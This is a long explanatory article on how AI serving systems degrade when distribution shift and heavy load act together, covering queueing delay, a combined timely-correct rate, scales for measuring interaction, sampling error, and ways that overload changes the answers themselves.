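# Joint degradation of AI system reliability under distribution shift and heavy load

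## What distribution shift, load and reliability mean in a running AI system

An AI system is reliable when it gives people correct answers early enough to act on. Engineers call any condition that lowers this reliability a stressor, and two stressors affect nearly every system in public use. Distribution shift means that the inputs, or the relation between inputs and right answers, differ from those on which developers built and tested the model. Heavy load means that more work arrives than the system can finish in time. Machine-learning researchers mostly study shift and performance engineers mostly study load, but the two can occur together. When a storm closes an airport, for example, the airline's chat assistant may receive ten times its usual traffic, much of it about a refund rule that the airline wrote that morning. Joint degradation is the loss of reliability under both conditions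 together.

### One request, from arrival to deadline

Suppose a stranded passenger asks the assistant whether the airline will pay for a train. The request first reaches a scheduler, a program that assigns it to one of several instances, each a copy of the model on its own hardware. If that instance is busy, the request waits in a queue. The processor then usually computes it together with other requests, in a group called a batch. A graphics processor can perform thousands of similar operations at once, so a single request would leave most of it idle. Most systems need some minimum batch size to use their hardware fully, according to *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), the paper behind a widely used industry speed test. But requests arrive at random, and a server that must limit its slowest response times may have to run smaller batches.

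A large language model works in two phases. It processes the whole prompt (the prefill), then produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to *Vesta* (2026), a study of scheduling for such models, the rate at which an instance completes requests depends on the model, the hardware, and how much of the prefill the instance can skip by reusing intermediate results from text it processed earlier. The same question therefore takes more computation on an instance that has no such results.

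Latency is the time from request to answer, and the deadline is the point after which an answer loses its value. Operators state their deadlines as service-level objectives (SLOs), such as 99% of answers within two seconds. The percentage matters as much as the time limit because a few long waits barely change the average. If one user in a hundred waits an extra minute, the average rises by only 0.6 seconds. MLCommons (2026), the consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmarks, sets two limits for the language model GPT-OSS 120B in its server test. At the 99th percentile, the first token must appear within 3 seconds, and each further token may take at most 80 milliseconds. An interactive test tightens these limits to 2 seconds and 15 milliseconds. For an answer of 1,250 tokens, the mean length in that benchmark, a system exactly at the limits would need about 103 seconds in the server test and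 21 in the interactive one. A service can therefore meet an SLO about tokens and still finish the answer too late for a user who needs all of it.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A supervised model learns from inputs X paired with correct answers Y. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict what students know, classifies distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes.

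In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not.

In label shift, the classes change in frequency, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. For example, suppose a certain set of symptoms appears in 60% of a symptom checker's users who have flu and 10% of those who don't. If 5% of users have flu, someone with those symptoms has a 24% probability of having it. If flu season raises that share to 30%, the probability rises to 72%, and the best guess for the same symptoms changes from "not flu" to "flu".

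In concept drift, the relation between inputs and answers changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. If a shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, the right answer to "Can I return shoes I bought three weeks ago?" changes from yes to no. The knowledge-tracing study calls this perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because the probability of an answer given an input, P(Y|X), is what a supervised model is trained to estimate.

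Covariate shift is also called population drift, and label shift is also called prior probability shift or target shift, according to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026). The paper also reports the criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow for common tasks, and it analyses a mixture of the two. The storm at the airport mixes all three kinds of shift because passengers phrase their questions in new ways, refund requests make up more of the traffic, and the rule that determines the right answer is new.

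By these definitions, a shift need not be harmful. A shift toward easier questions raises accuracy, and the damage from a given shift differs between models. *Drift Happens* (2026), a comparison of neural architectures on data that change over time, argues that robustness depends on both the size of the drift and how a model's built-in assumptions interact with the changing data. When a shift does cause harm, the harm tends to be hard to notice. A crashed server produces an error message, but a model that misreads its input returns a wrong answer in the usual format. *Robust AI*, a chapter of a machine-learning systems textbook, describes this as silent failure.

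### Load, utilisation and the queue

Load is the work that arrives per unit of time, so it depends on how many requests arrive and how much computation each needs. Utilisation is load divided by the most work the system can complete in the same time. For a single server that handles one request at a time, *Queue & AI* (2026) writes utilisation as the arrival rate multiplied by the mean service time, which is the fraction of time the server is busy. Four requests a second at 0.2 seconds each give a utilisation of 80%, and so do two requests a second at 0.4 seconds each.

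The simplest queueing model, which textbooks call M/M/1, links utilisation to delay:

mean time in system = service time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

To derive the formula, let T be the mean time in the system, s the mean service time and λ the arrival rate. On average, λT requests are in the system at any moment. A new request waits an average of s seconds for each of them and another s seconds for its own service, so T = s + λTs. Since λs is the utilisation, solving for T gives the formula. The table below shows the results for a mean service time of 0.2 seconds and a deadline of two seconds. Its last column assumes, as this model implies, that time in the system follows an exponential distribution with mean T.

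| Utilisation | Mean time as a multiple of service time | Mean time in system | Share of requests later than 2 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 0.4 s | 0.7% |
| 80% | 5 | 1.0 s | 13.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 2.0 s | 36.8% |
| 97% | 33 | 6.7 s | 74.1% |

Seven extra percentage points of utilisation add 0.07 seconds to the mean response time at 50% utilisation and 4.7 seconds at 90%. According to *Vesta*, extra work is "almost free" on a lightly loaded instance but adds a lot of delay on a nearly saturated one. The last column worsens at lower utilisation than the averages do. In this example, an SLO of 99% within two seconds already fails at about 54% utilisation, where the mean is still under half a second. At 100% and above the formula no longer applies, because the queue grows until the operator's system drops requests, the senders give up, or the service switches to a reduced mode that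 takes less work per answer.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). It also assumes that one server handles them one at a time, in order of arrival, from a queue with unlimited room, and that no request is abandoned while waiting. Service times must follow an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few long ones. The result is a long-run average, and a ten-minute burst may end before the system reaches it.

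The assumption about service times is the easiest to relax. *Queue & AI* uses the more general Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, in which mean waiting time grows with both the mean and the variance of service times. *BrownoutServe* (2025), which describes a system for serving language models under bursts, assumes nearly constant service times and describes this as reasonable when the batch size is one. At 80% utilisation and a mean service time of 0.2 seconds, constant service times reduce the mean time in the system from 1.0 to 0.6 seconds. A mixed workload has the opposite effect. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) models a server that spends a different fixed time on each type of question, depending on how many reasoning tokens the operator allows for it. If nine questions in ten take 0.1 seconds and the tenth takes 1.1, the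 mean service time is still 0.2 seconds and utilisation is still 80%, but the mean time in the system rises to 1.5 seconds.

Batching departs further from the queue formula's assumptions, since a batched server does not take requests one at a time. Abdelfattah, Tirumalai and colleagues (2026), in *Load Testing for Machine Learning Model Serving Systems at Scale*, describe how batching makes each request's latency depend non-linearly on how many others are in progress. Their tool at Meta, Vanguard, therefore finds capacity by experiment, raising and lowering the request rate to find the highest rate at which a model still meets its SLOs. One example they give of a violation is a 90th-percentile latency above 50 milliseconds for three consecutive measurement windows. The queue formula is a useful guide to the shape of the latency curve, which stays flat over a wide range of load and then rises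 steeply, but it is a poor forecast of where the steep part begins on a given machine.

### The timely-correct rate

Distribution shift mainly causes wrong answers and heavy load mainly causes late ones, so a measure of reliability under both conditions has to include correctness and timeliness. The timely-correct rate is the share of all requests that receive a correct answer before the deadline. Dropped requests count as failures.

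An invented example shows why accuracy and average latency cannot replace the timely-correct rate. In a quiet hour, the airline's assistant receives 1,000 requests and answers all of them, 90% correctly and 990 within the two-second deadline. If late answers are right as often as punctual ones, the timely-correct rate is 89.1%. After the storm, out of every 1,000 requests, the service drops 150 because the queue is full, answers 730 on time, in 0.8 seconds on average, and answers the other 120 late, in 3 seconds on average. Accuracy on answered requests is still 90% and average latency is 1.1 seconds, well under the deadline, but the timely-correct rate has fallen to 65.7%.

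Even that figure assumes that lateness and error are unrelated. The service gave 765 correct answers and 120 late ones. If every late answer was correct, only 645 requests succeeded, but if all 85 wrong answers were late, 730 did. To tell these cases apart, an operator has to record for each request both whether the answer was correct and whether it was late. Separate accuracy and latency reports cannot show this. They also cannot show whether shift and load interact, meaning that together they reduce reliability by more than their separate effects predict.

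Shift can even raise measured accuracy while the service gets worse. Suppose the model correctly answers 94% of the 850 familiar requests and 60% of the 150 about the new refund rule, for an overall accuracy of 88.9%. If the questions about the new rule are longer, and an overloaded server that rejects the longest requests first turns away all 150, accuracy on answered requests rises to 94%, but 150 passengers get no answer.

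### Why testers measure accuracy and speed apart

Testers usually measure accuracy offline, by running the model on a fixed set of questions with known answers, without timing it. They measure speed on a stream of requests whose answers nobody grades. There are practical reasons for this. Live traffic has no answer key, and grading takes computing time. OpenVINO's *Benchmark Client (Python)*, a speed tester for served models, neither validates responses nor estimates accuracy because, according to its documentation, doing so would disturb the timings. The two measurements also need different amounts of data. By the calculation in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, a test needs about 270,000 queries to establish a 99th-percentile latency with 99% confidence, whereas measuring accuracy takes one pass through the data set.

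MLPerf Inference is the best-documented case. Its load generator, the program that sends the test requests, has two modes. Accuracy mode covers the full data set, while performance mode uses only as much of it as the timing requires. In the 2019 design, the generator did not log answers in performance mode by default, so nobody checked them, and the organisers added a separate test to catch invalid ones. A valid submission still needs one run in each mode, according to MLCommons' *Question and Answering using Bert Large for IndySCC 2024*, and the folder layout in MLCommons' *Submission Generation* keeps the two runs' logs separate for every scenario.

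Version 6.0 of the benchmark, from 2026, widened the gap for one model, GPT-OSS 120B, because MLCommons used different data sets for the speed and accuracy runs for the first time. The speed run uses summaries of health articles at low reasoning effort. The accuracy run uses competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and coding problems at high effort, with targets such as 82.92% on the mathematics. A system therefore qualifies on work quite unlike the work used to measure its speed. MLCommons saw the risk and added two checks. One grades answers to the science questions with the system in performance mode. The other requires the mean output length in the speed run to stay within 10% of the reference implementation's. The graded check is the closest these rules come to measuring correctness under load, but it uses a familiar question set, so it involves no distribution shift.

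A newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, covers load much better. Each submission varies concurrency, the number of requests in progress at once. MLCommons (2026) plots only the operating points that submitters measured, because a line between them could imply performance that no system achieved. The MLCommons submission checker requires between 7 and 32 of these points, but only one accuracy result per model, which must meet a quality target. That single result might not show whether answers got worse at the highest concurrency. Vanguard, an example from inside a company, likewise measures performance under load without grading answers. Its metrics include latency, throughput, error rates and processor use.

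The separation may not be harmless, because there is evidence that a model's accuracy can change between testing and service even without overload. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) reports that the image classifier ResNet-152 scores 76.6% under one software runtime and 72.0% under two others. *Attention to Detail* (2026), a study of settings in the serving program vLLM, found that the choice of attention code and of prompt caching could change accuracy as much as changing the model's size. Both studies compared configurations, and neither varied load and shift together. The vLLM study also ran its requests through an offline batch interface, and it cautions that scheduling and caching may differ when the program runs as a server.

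Testers can measure correctness and performance under load in the same run. NVIDIA's *Accuracy Benchmarking*, part of the manual for its AIPerf tool, describes an option that grades answers during a speed test. Its example sends 15,000 requests from the exam-question set MMLU, ten at a time, but this is a standard question set with no shift in the inputs.

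## Deciding whether two stressors together do more harm than expected

An operator who grades answers during a speed test can run that test four times, on familiar and on shifted inputs, at light and at heavy load. Suppose the airline does this with its assistant and measures these invented timely-correct rates:

| | Light load | Heavy load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar inputs | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Shifted inputs | 0.85 | 0.70 |

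Shift alone lowers reliability by 10 points, load alone by 5, and the two together by 25, which is 10 points more than the sum of the separate losses. But adding the losses is only one way to predict the joint effect, and other reasonable methods give different answers.

### Three predictions from the same measurements

On the additive scale, each stressor removes a fixed number of successes per 100 requests, whether or not the other is present, so the expected success rate under both is 0.95 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.80.

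On the multiplicative scale, each stressor leaves a fixed fraction of the successes. Shift leaves 0.85/0.95, or 89.5%, and load leaves 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. The expected success rate under both is 0.95 × 0.895 × 0.947, or about 0.805.

The log-odds scale uses the odds of success, p/(1 − p), or the number of successes per failure. The odds are 19 at the baseline rate of 0.95, 5.67 at the rate of 0.85 under shift, and 9 at the rate of 0.90 under load, so shift multiplies the odds by 0.298 and load multiplies them by 0.474. Applying both factors to the baseline gives odds of 2.68, a rate of about 0.73. Statisticians take the logarithm because it turns these multiplications into additions. Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, works on this scale.

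| Scale | Expected joint rate | Observed minus expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | 0.800 | −10.0 points |
| Multiplicative | 0.805 | −10.5 points |
| Log-odds | 0.729 | −2.9 points |

So the same four measurements contain a large interaction on the additive scale and a small one on the log-odds scale.

The result of a multiplicative test also depends on whether one multiplies success rates or failure rates. In the example, the failure rate is 5% with neither stressor, 15% under shift, 10% under load and 30% under both. Shift triples the failure rate and load doubles it. Together they multiply it by six, so the interaction is zero on the scale of failure rates.

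A little algebra explains the difference. Let b be the rate with neither stressor, and s and l the rates with shift alone and load alone. The multiplicative prediction is sl/b and the additive one is s + l − b. Subtracting gives

multiplicative − additive = (s − b)(l − b) ÷ b

The gap is 0.10 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95, about half a point, for success rates and 0.10 × 0.05 ÷ 0.05, or 10 points, for failure rates. It is zero only if one of the stressors has no effect, so two stressors that each do harm must interact on at least one of the two scales. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives the same rule for any two causes of an outcome. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, a standard introduction from epidemiology, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is of little interest in itself.

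The same data can show more harm than expected or less, depending on whether we add or multiply the separate effects. In data that VanderWeele and Knol reproduce, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone, and 4.50% with both. The combined risk is well above the 1.51% predicted by adding the separate effects, but below the 5.79% predicted by multiplying them.

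### Which decision each scale serves

The additive scale suits decisions that depend on the number of failures. If a million shifted requests arrive under heavy load, an operator using the additive prediction would plan for 200,000 failures, but 300,000 would occur.

The additive scale also shows where spare capacity does the most good. Suppose the airline can move 100,000 requests from overloaded servers to idle ones. Moving familiar requests prevents 5,000 failures, and moving shifted ones prevents 15,000. A ratio would not show this difference, because heavy load doubles the failure rate in both groups. VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument about a scarce drug, and note that in the asbestos data, removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives. Thompson and Zhao (2020) report in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*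 that STROBE, a set of reporting guidelines for observational studies in medicine, describes a consensus that the additive scale is more appropriate for public-health and clinical decisions.

Multiplying success rates makes sense if shift affects only whether the assistant's answers are correct, load affects only whether they are on time, and correctness and lateness are independent. The timely-correct rate is then the share of correct answers times the share of on-time answers, so the joint rate should be about 0.805. A rate of 0.70 means that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Load may be changing the answers, shift may be slowing them down, or wrong answers may be more likely than correct ones to arrive on time.

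The log-odds scale helps show whether one stressor makes the other stronger or both just push requests closer to failure. In a simple model, each request has a margin and fails when it runs out, and each stressor takes a fixed amount from every margin. If margins follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, the two effects add exactly on the log-odds scale. Many requests that survive either stressor alone then have too little margin to survive both, so the joint loss in points exceeds the sum of the separate losses even though neither stressor has become stronger. The airline's joint rate of 0.70 is close to the 0.73 this model predicts.

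### Why no scale proves a mechanism

Even when the log-odds interaction is small, some requests can fail only when both stressors are present. Out of 100 requests, 15 fail under shift alone, 10 under load alone, and 30 under both together. At most 25 different requests fail under a single stressor, so at least 5 of the 30 would have survived either stressor alone.

If neither stressor ever rescues a request that would otherwise fail, the minimum is higher. The 5 requests that fail without a stressor then belong to both groups, so the groups contain at most 20 different requests between them, and at least 10 others fail only under both stressors. VanderWeele and Knol derive both bounds and warn that data cannot confirm the no-rescue assumption. That assumption is doubtful for AI systems, since rewording a question can make it easier. The bounds also require each request to exist in a familiar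 and a shifted form, like a question and its paraphrase. A change in the mix of topics provides no such pairs.

These tests use differences between rates, so they work on the additive scale. An analyst who checks only the log-odds interaction could miss requests that fail only when both stressors are present.

But the existence of such requests does not explain why they fail. Suppose the assistant drafts an answer and then checks it, and a request fails only if the draft is wrong and the check does not finish in time. Shift raises the share of wrong drafts from 25% to 75%, and load raises the share of unfinished checks from 20% to 40%. If wrong drafts and unfinished checks are independent, the failure rate is 5% with neither stressor, 15% with shift alone, 10% with load alone and 30% with both, the same as in the airline's table. Yet shift does not affect the checks, and load does not affect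 the drafts. VanderWeele and Knol give a similar example of a disease that develops in two independent stages.

The airline could also see the results in this table if heavy load made the server cut the new refund rule out of its prompts. In that case, load would directly worsen the effect of shift, and the fix would be different. Engineers have to inspect the drafts, the checks and the prompts to find out which explanation is right.

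The comparison also assumes that the four groups of requests differ only in shift and load. If the heavy-load test happened to use harder questions, part of the apparent load effect would come from the questions. How much this matters depends on what the operator plans to change. To decide where extra servers would help most, the airline needs the true effect of load within each kind of traffic, but it doesn't need to know why the shifted requests are more vulnerable. That reason matters when deciding whether to rewrite the refund rule. If the shifted requests do worse under load because they are long, a clearer rule would not fix the problem.

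### Combinations milder than expected

Two stressors can also do less harm together than their separate effects predict. Epidemiologists call this sub-additive or antagonistic, the term used in *Synergy and Attenuation of Work-Related Factors in Musculoskeletal Disorders*. In a hypothetical case from *Power for tests of interaction*, one exposure multiplies the odds of disease by 3 and another by 6. Adding their effects predicts a joint factor of 8 (3 + 6 − 1), but the joint factor is only 6, the same as for the stronger exposure alone.

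Overlap between the failures that each stressor causes can produce this pattern. Suppose the model misreads long questions about the new rule, and the questions that miss the deadline are also long. If all 5 of the extra failures that load causes are among the 10 that shift causes, the joint rate is 0.85, which is 5 points better than the additive prediction and 12 points better than the log-odds prediction.

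Overlap can also offset failures that occur only under both stressors. If 5 requests would fail under each stressor alone and another 5 fail only under the combination, the joint rate is 0.80, the same as if the two stressors had caused different requests to fail. An additive interaction of zero is therefore weak evidence that the stressors act separately.

Masking means that one failure hides another. Suppose load makes an otherwise perfect system drop 30 of every 100 requests at random, and shift makes it misjudge 20 of every 100. On average, 6 of the 20 requests it would have answered wrongly are among those it drops, so the total is 44 failures rather than the 50 predicted by adding the two effects. If the operator then buys enough servers to stop the drops, the timely-correct rate rises from 56% to 80%, but wrong answers reaching users also rise, from 14 to 20 per 100. Someone who tracked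 only wrong answers might conclude that the new servers had damaged the model.

Some combinations of stressors appear mild because of noise. In *ReliabilityBench*, a test of AI agents with injected faults, agents did better under a mix of faults than under rate limits alone, and Gupta (2025) suggests that mixed faults "partially cancel" as a result. But the difference was about 77 successes versus 75 out of 80 attempts each, and the mix contained fewer rate limits.

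### How the limits of a score imitate interaction

A success rate cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. If shift alone lowered a success rate from 0.95 to 0.40, and load alone lowered it from 0.95 to 0.30, the additive prediction for both together would be −0.25. Any possible result would then look less harmful than expected.

The limits have an effect well before a score reaches them. The table below applies the airline's two stressors to tests of different difficulty. In every row, shift multiplies the odds of success by 0.298 and load multiplies them by 0.474, with no log-odds interaction.

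| Rate with neither stressor | Shift only | Load only | Both | Additive interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 0.933 | −2.3 points |
| 0.95 | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.729 | −7.1 points |
| 0.80 | 0.544 | 0.655 | 0.361 | −3.7 points |
| 0.50 | 0.230 | 0.321 | 0.124 | +7.3 points |

Two testers could study the same system, and the one using moderately easy questions would report that the stressors make each other's effects worse, while the one using hard questions would report that the effects partly cancel.

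Deadlines cause a more extreme version of the problem. Suppose every answer takes 1 second, shift adds 0.6 seconds because the answers get longer, and load adds another 0.6 seconds of waiting. With a two-second deadline, every answer is on time under either stressor alone, at 1.6 seconds, and late under both, at 2.2 seconds. Because the on-time rate stays at 100% under each stressor alone, all of the damage seems to come from the combination. Recording response times as well as the on-time rate would show that each stressor causes a delay and that the two delays add up.

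A reversal in the direction of an effect is stronger evidence of interaction than a difference in its size. If heavy load lowers the success rate on shifted inputs but raises it on familiar ones, its effects have opposite signs on all of these scales, because each preserves the order of the rates. VanderWeele and Knol call this a qualitative interaction. It matters for decisions even when resources are unlimited, because a measure that helps one group of inputs harms the other.

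### The standard error of an interaction

All four rates come from samples, so the interaction has a margin of error. On the additive scale the interaction is

both − shift only − load only + neither

If the four cells are independent, their variances add, whether the rate enters with a plus or a minus. A cell with n requests and success rate p contributes p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root of the sum:

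standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + p₃(1 − p₃)/n₃ + p₄(1 − p₄)/n₄]

With 1,000 requests in each of the airline's four cells, the interaction has a standard error of 2.2 points. The standard error is 1.3 points for the effect of shift at light load and 1.2 points for the effect of load on familiar inputs. The interaction's error is larger because it includes sampling noise from all four cells, while each of the other effects involves only two.

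A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the interval for the additive interaction of −10 points runs from −14.3 to −5.7. With only 100 requests per cell, it would run from −23.5 to +3.5, and the airline could not rule out that the losses simply add.

The size of the penalty depends on how one defines a single effect. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, simulated 1,000 data points spread over four cells. The standard error was 1.26 for the interaction, 0.89 for the effect of one factor with the other held at its baseline, and 0.63 for the effect of one factor averaged over both levels of the other. The interaction's standard error is thus about 1.4 times that of a baseline effect and twice that of an averaged one. The factor of 16 in the title also assumes that the interaction is half as large as the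 averaged effect. In a follow-up that explains the calculation, Gelman (2023) stresses that this is an assumption about the application.

Gelman also shows why significance is a poor filter for interactions. Under the same assumptions, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the averaged effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. Interaction estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large. A published interaction without an interval may therefore be a chance result from a small test.

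The formula can overstate precision for a system under load because one long queue delays many requests at once. A thousand requests from a single overload therefore carry less information than a thousand independent ones. If the tester sends the same questions through all four cells, the results are also correlated across cells, and the calculation has to match each question's results across them.

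### What to report

Knol and VanderWeele (2012), in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, found that authors often give too little information for readers to judge an interaction on either the additive or the multiplicative scale. This is partly because logistic regression software reports interaction on the odds scale automatically, while the additive measure takes extra work. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies, in which 61% examined interaction or a related question but only one study reported an additive measure.

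A report should therefore publish the failure rates for all four cells, name the scale, and give the interval. The four rates matter most because readers can use them to compute the result on any other scale. For the airline, it would be accurate to report only that heavy load doubles failures on both familiar and shifted inputs, but readers could not tell from this that the rate rose from 5% to 10% on familiar inputs and from 15% to 30% on shifted ones.

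Stating the expected joint rate also helps, because ratios on different scales are hard to compare. In the airline's test, the observed success rate is 0.87 times the multiplicative prediction, and the observed odds are also 0.87 times the log-odds prediction. The first ratio means 10.5 fewer successes per 100 requests than predicted, and the second means 2.9 fewer.

With 1,000 independent requests per cell, the airline would report timely-correct rates of 0.95 with neither stressor, 0.85 with shift alone, 0.90 with load alone and 0.70 with both. On the additive scale, the expected joint rate would be 0.80, giving an additive interaction of −10 points (95% interval −14.3 to −5.7). On the log-odds scale, the expected joint rate would be 0.73, and the odds of success would be 0.87 times those expected (95% interval 0.57 to 1.32).

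## How heavy load changes the answers a system gives

The multiplicative prediction for the airline's assistant was based on the assumption that heavy load affects only whether answers arrive on time. Load can also change the answers themselves, in at least four ways. An answer can go out of date while it is delayed. The operator's system can switch to a method that uses less computation. A search or database lookup can time out, which leaves the model with incomplete inputs. And the size of a batch can alter the rounding in the model's arithmetic. Most experiments on these effects vary load or delay without also shifting the inputs, so most of what follows about shifted inputs is inference.

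### Answers that go out of date

Suppose a stranded passenger asks an AI assistant which trains still have seats. The assistant finds seats on the 14:05, but under heavy load its answer takes another minute to arrive, and by then the train is full. The answer is wrong when the passenger reads it, even though the model made no mistake.

Computer-vision researchers study this problem as streaming perception. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, tested object detectors on driving video. An ordinary test compares a detector's output with the frame it processed. The streaming test compares the detector's most recent finished output with the street at each moment. A slow detector loses points even if it located every car correctly, because the cars have since moved. Average precision, the usual score for detection, fell from 38.0 on the ordinary test to 6.2 on the streaming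 test. Tracking objects, forecasting their movement and choosing which frames to process raised it to 17.8. Simulating unlimited hardware raised it only to 20.3, because each frame still takes time to compute.

Li and colleagues also found that a detector can sometimes give fresher results by waiting for the next frame before it starts processing. Suppose a camera delivers a frame every 40 milliseconds and the detector needs 70 to process one. If the detector always starts immediately on the newest frame available, that frame is often already old, and the latest result is 120 milliseconds old on average. If it waits for the next frame each time, the average falls to 110 milliseconds.

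Delay can also distort a model's inputs. In *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied detectors that combine current and earlier camera images and were trained on frames arriving at a fixed rate. When computation is slow, the gaps between the frames they process become longer and less regular, which is a covariate shift. Accuracy therefore falls both because the inputs are unfamiliar and because the output is out of date. Peng and colleagues also compared the same detectors on a faster and a slower graphics processor. The slower one roughly approximates a busy machine because it has less computing power for each frame.

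| Detector | Frames per second, faster processor | Score | Frames per second, slower processor | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StreamPETR | 26.1 | 0.391 | 6.4 | 0.368 |
| BEVDet | 12.6 | 0.289 | 3.3 | 0.254 |
| BEVFormer | 2.4 | 0.310 | 0.3 | 0.074 |

StreamPETR lost 6% of its mean average precision on the slower processor, and BEVFormer lost 76%. BEVFormer beat BEVDet on the faster processor but did far worse than BEVDet on the slower one, so testing on idle hardware can lead to choosing the wrong model for a busy system.

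Language models show a similar reversal. In *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), models played six types of computer game. When the games paused for each decision, GPT-6.1-sol, which takes about 19 seconds to respond, beat Jev, which takes half a second, in five of the six. When the games kept running, Jev averaged 13.51 points out of 100 and GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51. In one game of Snake, a model chose to turn left, which was safe when it received the position. But its reply took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667, so the turn was fatal by the time it happened. These delays were the models' own response times, and queueing under heavy load would add to them.

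Contention for hardware can cause delays of the relevant size. *VUDA* (2026) ran a driving-perception model on a processor that was also drawing graphics. With the graphics program running at full speed, the median time per frame was around 69 milliseconds, about twice the 33 milliseconds available at 30 frames per second. The experiment measured latency but not accuracy.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, came closer to measuring lateness and shift together. They trained a small model to imitate a scripted "teacher" player in a shooting game that kept running while the model decided. They added a delayed teacher, which made the same decisions as the scripted player but waited as long as the model would have taken. The performance gap between the ordinary and delayed teachers measures the effect of lateness, and the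 gap between the delayed teacher and the model measures the effect of worse decisions.

On one computer, lateness lowered shooting accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points, and worse decisions lowered it by 6.3 to 8.6. On a second computer, which almost never skipped a step of the game, lateness no longer lowered accuracy, but worse decisions still lowered it by 5.6 points. Shin and colleagues consider the loss from worse decisions consistent with covariate shift, because the model's mistakes lead it into situations that were missing from the teacher's games. Retraining on those situations recovered about 3 points on each computer, but the researchers could not rule out that the model had simply learned its original task poorly.

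The same paper reports a measured case of masking in a simulated inspection line, where a default action replaced any decision made later than 400 milliseconds. Past that deadline, the difference between the teacher and the model vanished because the default replaced both their decisions. A better model would not have helped until someone fixed the delay.

When inputs shift, a given delay can cause a larger error if the world is also changing faster than usual. A car's position error is its speed multiplied by the delay, so at 50 kilometres an hour a delay of 100 milliseconds produces an error of 1.4 metres. Doubling either the speed or the delay adds 1.4 metres, but doubling both adds 4.2 metres, more than the 2.8 metres expected from summing the separate effects. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) similarly reports that the surroundings strongly affect the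 tradeoff between speed and accuracy in streaming tests. For the airline, the storm that lengthens the queue also makes seat availability change by the minute.

### Cheaper answers under load

When traffic rises, an operator can keep answers on time by having the system switch to a less accurate model that completes more requests on the same hardware. Systems researchers call this accuracy scaling. Three systems from 2023 and 2024 show the main variants. Loki switches between larger and smaller models in a multi-step pipeline once it has used all its hardware. SuperServe keeps one large network in memory and activates smaller parts of it, so it doesn't have to wait for another model to load. CascadeServe sends requests to a small model first and passes uncertain cases to a larger one, following a plan that depends on the load.

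Su, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Workload-Aware LLM Serving via Runtime Layer Swapping*, describe MorphServe, a system that can change a language model's precision in the middle of an answer. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. MorphServe keeps a quantised copy of each layer, which stores the same weights with fewer bits. When memory runs short or requests wait too long, it replaces some of the full layers with these copies. A layer of Llama 2 7B shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 gigabytes, and the swap takes about 6 milliseconds. This frees memory for working on more requests at once. When load falls, MorphServe restores the full layers. One answer can therefore begin at full precision and end with several layers quantised.

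Su and colleagues tested MorphServe on summarisation and reading-comprehension tasks, replaying 72-second stretches of recorded traffic. In the mode that favours accuracy, MorphServe cut the 95th-percentile wait for the first token to between a half and a quarter of what it had been. Quality scores fell by 0.11% to 2.18%, compared with 2.34% to 9.47% for a model that always used 4-bit weights.

The small loss may understate the drop in quality. The scores measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and a summary can share nearly all of them while giving the wrong refund period. The averages also include text produced at full precision, so if quantised layers reduce the quality of a quarter of the answers by 6%, the average falls by only 1.5%.

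*BELLMAN* (Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the full model and shortens its answers. Its controller, beLLMan, tracks the time between tokens, which rises early in an overload. When this time passes a threshold, the controller predicts how many words the answer would normally have, reduces that number by 5% to 20%, and adds an instruction to the prompt to write exactly the reduced number of words. On a workload of paper summaries, this cut total latency by up to a factor of eight.

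To check quality, Reddy and colleagues had another language model compare each summary with one from a run without the controller. Median similarity was 87% while the controller was shortening answers and 88% while it was not. The second figure is the right baseline because repeated summaries of the same paper differ anyway, so the typical loss was about one percentage point. But the median reduction in length was only 8%, and the median similarity doesn't show whether a few summaries may have lost something important. Reddy and colleagues suggest leaving code at full length to avoid errors.

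Their experiment happened to combine load with a mild shift. They trained the length predictor on papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where its average error was 36 words, then tested the controller on papers about internet measurement. They ran no matching test on ICLR papers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change of subject mattered. A larger shift could do more damage. If the predictor expects 300 words for an answer that needs 500, a 20% reduction leaves the model 240 words, less than half the necessary length.

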